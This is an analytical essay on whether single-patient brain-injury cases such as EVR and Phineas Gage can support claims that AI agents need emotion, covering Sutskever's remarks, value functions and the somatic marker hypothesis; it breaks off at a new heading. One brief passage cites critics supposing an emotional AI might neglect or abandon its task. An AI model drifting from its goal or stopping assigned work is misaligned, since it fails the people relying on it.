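# How much single-patient brain injury cases can support claims about AI agents

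## The argument from a brain-damaged patient to AI

Much of what neurologists know about the human brain comes from patients who lost an ability after injury, stroke, a tumour or surgery destroyed an area of brain tissue. Doctors call such an area a lesion, and a single-case study draws its conclusion from one such patient. In a few famous cases, patients with damage low in the front of the brain kept their intelligence but lost much of their normal emotion and began to make ruinous decisions. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from these patients that a machine will also need emotion, or something that serves the same function, to act well. "Acting well" can mean choosing competently or behaving decently towards others, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

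The area in question is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Anatomists disagree about exactly where it ends. Dolan (2026), in *Brain damage linked to "pseudopsychopathy" may not reduce the will to empathize*, describes a recent lesion study that compared people who had vmPFC damage with healthy adults and with patients who had injuries elsewhere in the brain. Any brain injury can upset a person's life, so only a difference between the vmPFC group and the other patients points to the vmPFC in particular. A report on one patient often lacks such a comparison.

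### Sutskever's patient

In a podcast interview published on 25 November 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever what in a human life corresponds to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the deep learning boom, co-founded OpenAI, and later founded Safe Superintelligence. He answered that people see a tiny fraction of the data a model does but know what they know more deeply, and that evolution might have an edge over pre-training. He then recalled a case he had read about.

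Sutskever described a man who no longer felt emotions after a brain injury, caused by either a stroke or an accident (Sutskever was not sure which). The man stayed articulate, solved little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he felt no sadness or anger and became "somehow extremely bad at making any decisions at all". He took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever asked what the case implies about the role of built-in emotions in making people viable agents. In AI, an agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. It takes an action, observes the result and chooses its next action, as a program does when it writes software, runs it and fixes the faults.

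Sutskever did not name the patient or cite a source. The story most resembles that of "Elliot" in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, and readers usually identify Elliot as the patient called EVR in journal articles. If Sutskever meant this patient, he got the cause of the brain damage wrong, because it was a tumour and the operation to remove it.

Patel suggested that what the man had lost was "almost value function-like", and Sutskever agreed that emotion should correspond to "some kind of a value function thing". The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, before the final outcome is known. In the usual notation:

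V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s ]

Here s is the present situation, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. E is the average over possible futures, given how the agent tends to behave, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less.

Without such an estimate, a model learns nothing until it has finished a problem. In the training that Sutskever described, the model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, a grader scores it, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, if a model concludes after a thousand steps of reasoning that an approach is hopeless, that conclusion could serve as an immediate training signal for the step where it chose that approach. Sutskever's human example was a teenager learning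 to drive, whose unease when it is going badly plays the same role as a falling V(s). The teenager has this sense from the first minutes and is ready to drive after ten hours.

He hedged nearly all of this. He said the missing ingredient "may or may not be possible" to get from pre-training. When Patel pressed him, he said that it could come from there, but that this was "not 100% obvious". He doubted that machine learning had a great analogy for emotion, since value functions did not play a very prominent role in practice at the time. His fullest statement of the lesson was about people. He said that maybe the case suggests that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hardcoded, and that maybe people need this to be effective in the world. A few minutes later he added that value functions make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything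 an engineer can do with one "you can do without, just more slowly".

Together, these remarks do not amount to a claim that AI agents need emotion. If emotion is the human value function, and a value function only saves time, then an agent without one is only at a disadvantage. The analogy also has a gap, because Sutskever's "more slowly" is about training, whereas the man in the story had done his learning long before and failed when he had to choose. Slowness would fit his trouble choosing socks but would not explain his bad financial decisions.

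### Stronger and weaker readings

Other writers have drawn much broader conclusions from the same patients. *Caring Machines*, an essay on Edge's 2015 question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, begins with EVR and soon makes a general claim: "Making a decision requires emotion." It argues that deciding means wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is an emotional state. On this account, wanting arises in circuits deep in the brain and passes forward to the vmPFC, where the options compete. No formula settles whether to have pizza or a burrito, so people choose the one they feel they want more. Without that feeling, EVR gets stuck on decisions about lunch, a doctor's appointment or the colour of a pen. The essay compares him to severely depressed patients who stay in bed because they expect pleasure from nothing. It concludes that a machine that thinks but cannot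 feel would be equally inert, so nobody need fear it.

The problem with the argument is that "wanting" can mean either a feeling or just a ranking of options. A chess program scores each possible move and plays the one with the highest score, whether or not it feels anything. If wanting is a feeling, the patients may show that humans rely on it to choose, but they cannot show that all choosing requires it. If wanting is any ranking of options, then every agent wants, and the thesis no longer needs the patients as support. The prediction of inertness has also fared badly, because the models that Sutskever described in 2025 were already taking thousands of actions on a single problem. A defender of the thesis would have to reply that those models feel something or that they are not making decisions.

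Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a reading of machine learning through Martin Heidegger's philosophy, makes Sutskever's claim stronger than it was. Shakeri credits him with pointing to emotion as the "necessary" value function for intelligence, on the evidence of "patients with prefrontal damage" who are paralysed by infinite deliberation because nothing matters to them. In the interview, Sutskever describes one patient who deliberated for hours, does not explain why, and never uses the word "necessary". Shakeri adds his own argument that a machine's value function is an arbitrary learned number with nothing at stake behind it, so a machine can copy what emotion does for a search without caring about the result. He concludes that decisions with irreversible consequences need a human who can suffer from them.

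According to *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), the memory systems of current language models retrieve the facts of a past event without the emotional response that went with it. The paper calls this "precisely the deficit" of Damasio's vmPFC patients, who understand which options are bad but fail to avoid them, and proposes injecting an emotion signal back into the model as a remedy.

A similar argument concerns AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. On this view, human reasoning developed within older motivational systems and still depends on them. Damage to the vmPFC cuts this link, leaving a person who reasons correctly but makes bad decisions. Developers mostly train values into a language model after it has learned to reason, so one should expect those values to be similarly brittle. The worry is reasonable, but the patients add little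 support for it. They lost the link after decades of normal life, whereas the worry about the model is that developers did not build the link in from the start. In any case, researchers can test an AI system for brittle values directly.

The story can just as easily be read the other way. In Sutskever's telling, a man lost all his emotions but still spoke well, solved puzzles and passed tests. So much survived the loss that emotion looks like one source of information among several. A system that has always settled uncertain choices by other means may not need it, even though a person who has relied on it all his life will be in serious trouble without it.

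Researchers have the same disagreement about building emotion into machines. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a growing group who consider emotion essential to general AI. Critics reply that emotion is irrelevant to the core tasks of many systems and could do harm. They argue that a system with negative emotional states might put regulating those states ahead of its work, and so delay the task, drift from the goal or stop altogether.

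### The steps of the argument

None of the versions above sets out everything it relies on. Written out, the route from the patient to the machine has five steps:

1. The record is accurate. The patient really did lose his emotions, keep his intelligence and decide badly.
2. The patient is typical. Other people with the same damage show the same pattern.
3. The damage removed emotion and little else.
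4. The missing emotion caused the bad decisions.
5. What holds for humans holds for AI agents.

The patient's loss of emotion may have been less complete than the record suggests. Brain functions are widely distributed, and it is hard to see why a man with no feelings at all would even open his sock drawer. If the loss was severe but partial, the comparison with AI is weaker, because a man whose emotions are weakened or out of balance is a poor model of a machine that never had any.

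A single case can refute a universal claim. If one person feels nothing and still does well on intelligence tests, then doing well on them does not require feeling. But one patient cannot show what usually follows from an injury, and famous cases are seldom typical.

A lesion that impairs emotion can impair other faculties too, because the same tissue may also serve planning or the comparison of options. At least three explanations would fit the same patient. The loss of emotion may have spoiled his decisions, which is roughly what Damasio proposed in his somatic marker hypothesis, the theory that bodily emotional signals steer people towards good options. The injury may have damaged emotion and decision-making separately, with neither loss causing the other. Or the damage to thinking may have caused the loss of emotion, since a man who can no longer picture the consequences of a choice has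 little to dread or look forward to. Even a careful description of his symptoms is not enough to tell which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether "emotion and little else" describes a definite kind of damage. A hunch that a business partner is dishonest is partly a feeling and partly a judgement, so an injury that abolished such hunches could be called emotional or cognitive damage, depending on who described it.

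The move from humans to AI agents is a different kind of step, because no further facts about patients can justify it. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that emotions play a useful and sometimes critical role in the human brain but holds that AIs are unlikely to have them. These claims are consistent, because a part can be critical to one design and absent from another that does the same job. Sutskever's rule of thumb for borrowing from the brain is to ask whether a feature is fundamental. For example, the neuron was worth copying, while the folds of the brain probably do not matter. The case of the man with the socks does not settle whether emotion is fundamental in this sense.

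### Three conclusions

People who cite the patients draw different conclusions. The most modest is that emotion helps humans decide, which is roughly what Sutskever claimed. This conclusion depends only on the four steps about patients.

*Caring Machines* concludes that every capable agent, human or artificial, needs some counterpart to emotion. This necessity claim requires more support than arguments from humans to AI usually provide. Showing that AI agents would benefit from a counterpart is not enough, because the claim rules out every capable design without one, including designs nobody has tried. A single agent that chose competently with nothing resembling emotion would be a counterexample. Whether the claim holds also depends on what counts as a counterpart. A value function might count, but if any internal estimate of how things are going is enough, the claim becomes very easy to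 satisfy and has little to do with emotion.

The last conclusion, the decency claim, is that an AI without a counterpart to emotion will not treat others well. Sutskever's story offers no evidence on this. The man spent hours choosing socks and lost money on bad decisions, but these harmed only him, and nobody in the interview suggests that he became cruel or dishonest. The necessity claim doesn't support the conclusion either, because an agent could have whatever competence requires and still be ruthless. Edge's essay distinguishes having feelings from caring about others. According to the essay, sharks and dolphins both feel, but only dolphins feel for others, so anyone who builds a machine that can feel must also give it the capacity to care. On those premises, an unfeeling machine is harmless and the danger begins with emotion, which is nearly the opposite of the decency claim.

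Some evidence suggests that concern for others can survive damage to the rest of a person's emotional life. Sutskever said that even people with emotional problems and strange mental conditions tend to care about their social standing, though he cited no study. In Dolan's report, patients with vmPFC damage chose tasks that call for empathy as often as healthy adults and patients with other injuries. Choosing a laboratory task is a weak measure of decency, and Dolan adds that people with such an injury may still be willing to empathise even when they fail to do it.

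## What was recorded about EVR and Phineas Gage

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio first described EVR in 1985, in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation*, published in *Neurology*. (Ablation means the removal of tissue.) In his 1994 book, Damasio told what appears to be the same story and compared his patient with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron bar through the head in 1848. Other writers later retold the story, and some details changed between accounts.

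### The 1985 case

EVR was a successful accountant and comptroller. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him before his illness as happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community. Then his personality changed, and doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the membranes that cover the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes. He had surgery at 35. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, report that the resulting lesion included the underside of the frontal lobes and the lower part of their inner surfaces.

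He went back to work three months later, then quit to invest in a building partnership with a former colleague whom the company had fired, and lost all his savings. Several other employers then dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation, although his basic skills, manners and temper were fine. His wife left him and he moved in with his parents. He remarried, divorced again, and then considered marrying a woman 14 years older than himself. He hoped she would back a luxury travel business in which he would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

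At home, EVR could take a whole day to shave and wash his hair. He compared brands and prices at length before making small purchases. He refused to throw away dead houseplants, six broken fans, five broken television sets and three bags of empty orange juice cans.

His test results showed none of this. Two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120 and a performance IQ of 108, where the population average is 100, and a memory score of 140. His results on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, were normal. He did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but EVR completed all six categories in only 70 sorts.

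EVR was sensible about imaginary problems too. In one, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a patient after learning that the patient once had to resort to cannibalism to survive. EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man and not to judge him. One evaluation concluded that EVR's troubles were emotional and psychological, with no neurological cause, and that psychotherapy could help.

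Examiners measured EVR's IQ and memory and heard his answers to the imaginary problems directly. They did not see the failed partnership, the dismissals or the long time he spent shaving, so they had to rely on EVR and the people around him. The time he spent shaving is easier to exaggerate than a bankruptcy or a divorce, which leaves documents behind. The description of EVR before the tumour also comes from people who knew him.

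Emotion hardly comes into it. Loring and Meador's summary contains no mention of lost feeling, and Eslinger and Damasio's title is about higher cognition.

### Elliot

Nine years later, in *Descartes' Error*, Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, a man in his thirties who lived in the care of a sibling. Elliot could not hold a job, but the authorities were refusing him disability benefits. Several professionals had declared his mental faculties intact, which suggested that he was lazy or even faking an illness. Damasio concluded that the illness was real, and Elliot got his benefits back. Faking was never a very plausible explanation, because someone faking brain damage would have good reason to do badly on tests, and Elliot did very well on them.

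Elliot and EVR are almost certainly the same person, though this is an inference from matching details. Damasio does not identify Elliot as EVR in this chapter. His notes explain that he used pen names and left out identifying details, and the chapter's references do not include the 1985 article. But each man had a meningioma, a disreputable business partner, a bankruptcy, a short second marriage and a collection of junk. Each finished the card sorting test in 70 sorts, and each was judged to have "adjustment problems" that called for psychotherapy. Eslinger, then Damasio's student, helped to examine Elliot. The two accounts differ in minor details. EVR lived with his parents and Elliot with a sibling, and EVR quit the job he had returned to, whereas Elliot's employer dismissed him.

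The book also reports scans showing far more damage on the right side than on the left. On the right, the damage had destroyed the white matter in the core of the frontal lobe, which connects the cortex to the rest of the brain, so a large part of the right frontal cortex no longer worked. The vmPFC was the most damaged area, but the lesion extended well beyond it, so treating EVR as a man missing only his vmPFC oversimplifies his case.

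Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver gave Elliot five tasks about social life. Elliot thought of as many ways out of awkward situations as the comparison group did. He considered the consequences of breaking a social rule more often than they did, and he scored well in an interview on moral reasoning. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio points out that in nearly all of these tasks Elliot had to give ideas or reasons but did not have to make a choice. He also didn't have to rethink his answers in response to other people's reactions, as he would in life.

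The largest addition concerns emotion. Damasio admits that he had been too concerned with Elliot's intelligence and paid little attention to his feelings. When he came back to the case after a break, he noticed that Elliot described his own ruin as a spectator would. Damasio saw no sadness or impatience in him in many hours of conversation. Relatives gave a similar account. After one session viewing pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said without being asked that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did.

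A clinician, the family and Elliot himself all agreed that his emotions were reduced. That is better support than most anecdotes have, but weaker than the evidence for his intelligence, because Damasio assembled this account after his view of the case had begun to change, and nobody had measured Elliot's emotions before he fell ill. Damasio also describes emotion that was "reduced", not absent. Elliot had a quiet sense of humor, rarely lost his temper and got over it at once when he did, and wanted to win when he played the laboratory's card game.

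### How the story changed

In *How We Decide* (2009), a popular book about the neuroscience of choice, Jonah Lehrer writes that Elliot walked into Damasio's office in 1982, a few months after surgeons had cut out a small tumour. In Damasio's account, the tumour was the size of a small orange. Elliot had lost several jobs, divorced twice and tried psychotherapy by the time the two men met, so the gap was probably longer than a few months. The table compares the clinical accounts with Lehrer's version, Sutskever's version and the Edge essay *Caring Machines*.

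| Item | Clinical accounts | Retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Socks | Not in Damasio's chapter or Loring and Meador's summary; the closest match is whole days of shaving and hair-washing | He took hours to choose socks (Sutskever) |
| Lunch | He could take hours to decide where to dine | He could not decide where to eat lunch (Lehrer) |
| Pens | Not in Damasio's chapter or Loring and Meador's summary | He could not choose between a blue and a black pen (Lehrer); the Edge essay also has the pen |
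| Emotion | Much reduced, with rare and brief anger | He "felt nothing" (Lehrer); he no longer felt emotions (Sutskever) |
| Tests | Normal or better on standard tests, but he lost heavily in a gambling task | He seemed fine on tests (Sutskever) |
| Decisions | Slow over small matters, rash over large ones | He was "incapable of making a decision" (Lehrer) |
| Appointment | A story about an unnamed patient | A story about EVR (Edge essay) |

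Some of these changes are harmless. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes the original article on EVR's trouble choosing a restaurant: "deciding where to dine might take hours", while he went through each restaurant's seating plan and menu. If Sutskever misremembered restaurants as socks, his point is unaffected.

The claim that EVR could not make decisions is a more serious distortion. He went into business despite his friends' warnings and married a woman neither his family nor his friends approved of. A man unable to make decisions would not have lost his savings in business. Lehrer also reports the failed businesses, on the same page as the diagnosis they contradict.

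The claim that Elliot lost all emotion is the change in the retelling that matters most for the argument about AI, and Damasio is partly responsible for it. He wrote that he "never saw a tinge of emotion" in Elliot, and Lehrer quotes the line. Two sentences later, Damasio mentions outbursts of anger, which Lehrer leaves out.

Specialists also make mistakes. In *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) are careful to claim only that EVR did well on "virtually all conventional" measures. But they also refer to the end of his "decades-long marriage", which seems unlikely because he had his operation at 35.

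### The icy road and the two dates

Two of the best-known stories in *Descartes' Error* are about a patient with vmPFC damage whom Damasio does not name. In one, the man drove to the laboratory on a winter day after freezing rain. When Damasio asked about the journey, he calmly said it had been fine and had only required some attention to the proper procedures for driving on ice. He had seen cars and trucks skid off the road because their drivers ignored those procedures. A woman just ahead of him had hit a patch of ice, braked in panic and gone into a ditch. He had then driven over the same patch without trouble.

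According to Damasio, most people would have had to fight the urge to brake, but this man did not have it. Damasio writes that the lack of a normal emotional signal was "enormously advantageous" in this situation.

The next day Damasio offered the same patient two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The man took out his appointment book and spent most of a half-hour listing reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. The investigators then told him to come on the second date. He answered "That's fine", put the book away and left.

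Both stories therefore concern one man on consecutive days, who may or may not be EVR. Damasio uses the name Elliot elsewhere in the book but calls this man only "one of our patients", and by then his group had studied twelve people with similar damage. The Edge essay nevertheless says the trouble over an appointment was EVR's. Lehrer treats EVR and this man as separate patients, but when he quotes the appointment story, he cuts the words in the middle where Damasio refers back to the calm drive over the ice. Readers of that passage therefore don't learn that the muted emotion that wasted half an hour may also have kept a car on the road.

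Neither story is strong evidence. Several investigators watched the man deliberate over the appointment, but Damasio knew about the drive only from the man's own account. Many people with ordinary emotions get across icy roads, so his safe arrival does not show that calmness saved him. In the appointment story, the dates were probably about equally good, and he immediately accepted one once somebody else had picked it. He may have had trouble stopping a task, or he may not have noticed that the people around him were losing patience. Even on Damasio's reading, the same deficit helped the man on the road and hurt him the next day when he had to choose a date, so the two stories do not support a simple rule that more emotion makes for better decisions.

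### Phineas Gage

Gage was using an iron bar to pack sand over an explosive charge when the charge went off and drove the bar through his skull. He survived, and his doctor, John Harlow, published a report that year, mainly about Gage's physical recovery. Harlow only hinted at a mental change. He wrote that Gage was "very childish", went for a long walk in the cold and damp without an overcoat, and would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from a riverbed. Harlow promised to describe the mental effects later and did so twenty years afterward.

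Henry Bigelow of Harvard examined Gage and in 1850 declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Loring and Meador report that, of the 14 references to Gage in American medical journals before 1868, 11 relied on Bigelow's version and none described a change in behaviour. For two decades, doctors cited Gage as proof that a man could lose much of his frontal lobes and be no worse off. Bigelow's and Harlow's conclusions roughly matched their training. Bigelow's had inclined him to doubt that different parts of the brain do different things, while one of Harlow's teachers had taken phrenology seriously, the doctrine that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain.

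Harlow's 1868 report is the source of the famous description of Gage. His employers had thought him their most efficient foreman, but after the accident they would not give him his job back. He had become fitful, profane, impatient of advice and quick to drop one plan for another. Harlow published this description years after Gage died. It is a few lines long, includes no tests and does not establish a loss of emotion. Damasio thinks Gage probably had the same emotional defect as Elliot, but concedes that the record "does not allow us to be certain". When Damasio retells the accident, he supplies some of the dialogue himself and marks it with "I imagine".

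Later researchers have drawn large conclusions from very little evidence. *Economic and social values in the brain* treats Gage's remark about the pebbles as a sign that he could no longer judge what things were worth, and pairs it with EVR's trouble choosing restaurants. But Gage made the remark in the first months after a severe head wound, and he may have been confused or joking.

Nobody examined Gage's brain, so the site of his injury is also a reconstruction. For a study published in 1994, Hanna Damasio's team obtained photographs and measurements of the skull from a museum in Boston. They built a computer model of the skull, fitted a brain of similar size inside it, and simulated the paths the bar could have taken through the holes in the bone. They concluded that the bar had damaged the vmPFC on both sides, the left more than the right. This method relies on a substitute brain and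 cannot show what bleeding and infection destroyed afterwards. In *The Tale of Phineas Gage, Digitally Remastered* (2004), Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos used a CT scan of the skull itself and placed the damage in the left frontal lobe only. If they are correct, Gage and EVR had quite different injuries, since EVR's was worse on the right side.

The usual account of Gage's later life is the weakest part of his story. Damasio presents both Gage and Elliot as men "no longer capable of succeeding as an independent human being". The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan reviewed the surviving documents for *An Odd Kind of Fame* (2000) and reached a much more favourable view. Gage worked in a livery stable in New Hampshire for about a year and a half. In 1852 he left for Chile, where he spent several years looking after horses and driving a six-horse coach. Harlow had mentioned these jobs in 1868,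 but most later writers left them out. A coach driver had to keep to a timetable, manage the team on bad roads and deal with passengers, and Gage did this in a foreign country.

In *Rehabilitating Phineas Gage* (2010), Macmillan and Matthew Lena added the testimony of a doctor who had known Gage in Chile and had noticed no mental impairment. On its own, that testimony is no stronger evidence than Bigelow's verdict, but Gage's years of steady work are harder to dismiss. Macmillan also corrected the year of Gage's death to 1860. Harlow had mistakenly given it as 1861, and Loring and Meador repeat the error.

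Macmillan suggests that the fixed routine of Gage's job helped him recover. EVR might have needed a similar routine, but this is a guess because nobody reports having tried it. Damasio describes how Elliot, when sorting a client's papers, might spend a whole day reading one of them, or an afternoon deciding whether to file them by date or by size. He could still do each part of the work but lost track of what it was for.

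### What the records support

The contrast between EVR's test scores and his life is the safest part of the record to rely on. He reasoned well about problems that others gave him, but ran his own affairs disastrously. His feelings were also much weaker than before, according to everyone in a position to notice. People can use these facts in arguments about AI, provided they don't describe his weakened feelings as absent or say he made no decisions when he made reckless ones.

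EVR's emotional flatness, rash investments and lengthy comparisons of restaurants all followed one large injury. No observer saw the loss of feeling come first and lead to the bad decisions, so we cannot conclude from the record that it caused them.

Gage's case is very weak evidence for the argument. His doctor recorded no loss of emotion, researchers disagree about which parts of his brain the iron bar destroyed, and he held a demanding job for years after the injury.

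## What the somatic marker hypothesis claims

The case records don't show whether EVR's loss of feeling caused his bad decisions. Damasio thought it did, largely by elimination. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996), he explains that he saw nothing in his vmPFC patients' test results that could account for their decisions, so he reasoned that their abnormal emotions must play an important part.

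Ruling out alternatives works only if none is overlooked, and the tests of the time may have missed some other fault. But Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis (from the Greek *soma*, meaning body) also describes how emotion could guide a choice, and other researchers can test that mechanism.

### How a marker forms and works

The process starts when a person does something and the pleasant or painful result changes the state of the body, including the heart, gut, muscles and blood chemistry. Many areas of the brain record the facts of the episode, such as who was there, what the options were and what followed. In Damasio's account, the vmPFC records only the link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state, because the brain can recreate the state on demand.

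When the person later faces a similar situation, they imagine what might follow from each option, which activates the link. The vmPFC then signals the amygdala, a brain structure that helps trigger emotional responses, and the body returns to roughly its earlier state. This reaction occurs while the person is imagining the outcome and marks that outcome as good or bad.

If the person notices the reaction, it works as an alarm or an incentive. If they don't, it can still bias them towards or against an option, perhaps through the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. This can happen before or during deliberation. Either way, the person drops some options almost at once, leaving fewer to think about.

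Damasio suggested that markers support reasoning rather than replace it, by making a problem small enough that weighing costs and benefits becomes practical. He thought they also strengthen attention and working memory, which holds information in mind for short periods, and may help people suppress a habitual response. He expected them to matter most when the future is very uncertain and past experience ought to count, as in most personal and social decisions.

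### The "as-if" route

Damasio proposed two routes for the returning signal. In the "body loop", the body changes, for example when the heart speeds up or the stomach tightens, and nerves report the change to the somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain that registers the state of the body. In the "as-if body loop", the vmPFC and related areas signal the somatosensory cortex directly. It then takes on the pattern that a tight stomach would have produced, even though the stomach hasn't tightened.

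In their critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) compare the as-if loop to how the brain controls movement by predicting what a limb is about to do without waiting for feedback from the limb. The main advantage is speed. Damasio believed that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that adults may use the as-if loop more often.

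### Primary and secondary inducers

In a 2005 article for economists, Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara distinguished two kinds of trigger for a bodily state. A primary inducer is something present that sets off a reaction, such as a snake on the path. A secondary inducer is a thought or memory of such a thing, like remembering the snake the next day when deciding where to walk. They proposed that the amygdala plays the main role for primary inducers and the vmPFC for secondary ones.

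The distinction matters because a person making a choice can only imagine its outcomes. A patient with vmPFC damage should therefore still jump at a loud noise and react to losing money, but should feel no emotion at the thought of losing it.

One experiment that Dunn and colleagues describe fits this division. Researchers showed participants a visual signal that reliably came before a loud noise. They measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Patients with vmPFC damage learned to react to the signal, but patients with amygdala damage did not.

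An earlier experiment from Damasio's group is harder to interpret. Healthy people, vmPFC patients and patients with other brain injuries looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. All three groups had normal skin responses to sudden noises and deep breaths, but the vmPFC patients did not respond to the disturbing pictures. Linquist and Bartol point out in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers* that the same patients responded normally when they described the pictures aloud, so their bodies could still produce the reaction. Linquist and Bartol suspect a problem of perception. The experiment also involved no decisions, so it cannot show how the missing reaction would have affected them.

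### A loan, with and without the vmPFC

Suppose Anna once lent a friend $500. The friend stopped answering her calls, and for weeks her stomach tightened whenever his name came up. A year later a neighbour asks her for $500 to repair his van.

Anna pictures handing over the money and then asking for it back. The second scene resembles what happened with her friend, so it activates the link in her vmPFC. Her stomach tightens, or her brain responds as if it had. Lending now looks bad to her before she has calculated anything. She might refuse at once, or think harder about repayment and offer $100.

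Without her vmPFC, Anna still remembers the first loan and can explain why lending to friends is risky. She still jumps if the neighbour slams a door. But picturing the lost money no longer produces a reaction, and in Damasio's words the options become "virtually equalized". She has to work out the answer from the neighbour's income, the price of the repair and the value of staying on good terms. This takes a long time, and she may leave out the lesson of the first loan. Damasio therefore predicts slow and error-prone decisions, and he calls random or impulsive decisions "a related pattern". Anna might think about the loan for a week or hand over the money immediately. She should be as good as ever at choices with little emotional history, such as working out which of two buses arrives sooner.

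A marker can also mislead. If the neighbour is reliable, Anna's gut feeling about him is wrong. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) accept that emotions sometimes lead to bad decisions and that vmPFC patients do better than healthy people on certain tasks. Shiv (2005) predicted, for example, that patients with impaired emotion would make better choices than other people when offered gambles that pay off on average.

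### Two hypotheses under one name

The somatic marker hypothesis is hard to prove wrong because it allows for both prolonged indecision and snap decisions. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, argues that Damasio's writings contain two separate hypotheses.

According to the general version, which she calls SMH-G, bodily signals embody a person's preferences, so nobody can choose without them. A person without these signals would therefore procrastinate, get lost in reasoning and fail to act.

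The other, SMH-S, is that people need markers to take an option's long-term results into account. If so, a person without markers should still choose readily, but pick whichever option brings a reward soonest.

Colombetti traces the confusion to the descriptions of EVR. The 1985 article reports that he "rarely acted on impulse" and spent far too long on details, yet he also lost his savings in a reckless partnership.

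The general hypothesis is needed to explain the sock story. Wearing the wrong socks matters very little, so a man who merely ignored the distant future should get dressed quickly. Bechara and Damasio's article for economists similarly describes a patient who takes a very long time to choose between two brands of cereal. The bad financial decisions in Sutskever's story fit the farsightedness hypothesis better. *Caring Machines* also relies on the general hypothesis, since it claims that all decisions require emotion.

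A gambling experiment is poorly suited to supporting the general hypothesis, because anyone who keeps placing bets is making choices. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game Damasio's group used, vmPFC patients kept returning to the losing decks, which Colombetti takes as a sign that they had preferences. Patients with amygdala damage also kept choosing cards, although they had no skin response even to winning or losing.

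A gambling experiment could support the farsightedness hypothesis if the bad options paid well at once but cost more later, and if people without the bodily signal chose them more often than other people did. Colombetti argues that the Iowa task does not meet the first condition. She suggests offering people a small reward now or a larger one later, and checking whether bodily signals come before choices of the larger reward but not before choices of the smaller one.

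A defender could answer that a single loss produces both patterns. Without markers, all distant outcomes look alike to the person, who then grabs whatever is attractive right now and dithers when nothing is. This answer is reasonable, and it would explain how the same man could be reckless with his savings and unable to choose from a menu. But it assumes that immediate rewards still attract someone without markers. If they do, some preferences do not depend on markers, and the general hypothesis is false as stated.

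### Where in a decision markers act

Damasio's usual account places markers at the point where a person weighs the options. Linquist and Bartol argue that his own evidence points elsewhere. They divide a decision into five stages:

1. Noticing that a decision is due.
2. Generating options.
3. Deliberating, which includes finding the relevant considerations and knowing when to stop.
4. Evaluating, which includes giving each option a value and ranking the results.
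5. Carrying out the choice.

They call the middle three the core stages and the other two peripheral. They count how many hypotheses Damasio's statements allow. Deliberation and evaluation each have two parts, so there are six places before the final stage where a marker could act. At each place, it could improve speed, accuracy or both, and it could be necessary or merely helpful. That makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 versions. At the final stage, a marker could only supply motivation, and it could again be necessary or merely helpful. This adds two versions, for a total of 38.

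The main evidence offered is EVR's good results on Saver's tasks. In one, he planned how to reach a social goal and scored above normal for relevance. If markers were necessary for generating options or deliberating, and his injury had removed them, he should have done badly. But the tasks left out two stages, since the examiner told him when there was a problem to solve and he never had to act on his answers.

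To show how a marker might work at the first stage, Linquist and Bartol imagine a girl whose mother scolds her for chasing a ball into the road. The next time the ball rolls away, the sight of the road sets off a bodily alarm that interrupts the game. The alarm makes her notice that she has a decision to make, but does not help her compare options. For the last stage, they cite the 1985 article's remark that EVR "was not spontaneously motivated for action". He may have known what to do but lacked the motivation to do it.

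This explains the gap between EVR's test scores and his life better than Damasio's account does, but it has more trouble explaining why he couldn't choose a restaurant. EVR knew he had to pick one, and he was motivated enough to drive to each of them to see how busy it was, yet he could not settle on one. That looks like a failure to stop deliberating or to rank the results. Linquist and Bartol reply that he may have chosen a restaurant and then lost the will to go in, or that his injury acted like a loose wire, so that he sometimes missed decisions and sometimes got too many prompts to decide. The loose-wire explanation is weak because it could fit almost any behaviour.

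EVR's comment to Saver that he still wouldn't know what to do also suggests trouble with choosing. Saver and Damasio reported that he was reluctant to choose in the moral reasoning task and needed prompting, but they did not measure his hesitation, and according to the 1985 article he answered such problems without hesitating. All of this evidence comes from one patient, and Linquist and Bartol call the anecdotes "at most suggestive". This evidence is enough to show that a marker could be something other than a way of comparing options.

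### Can anyone refute the theory?

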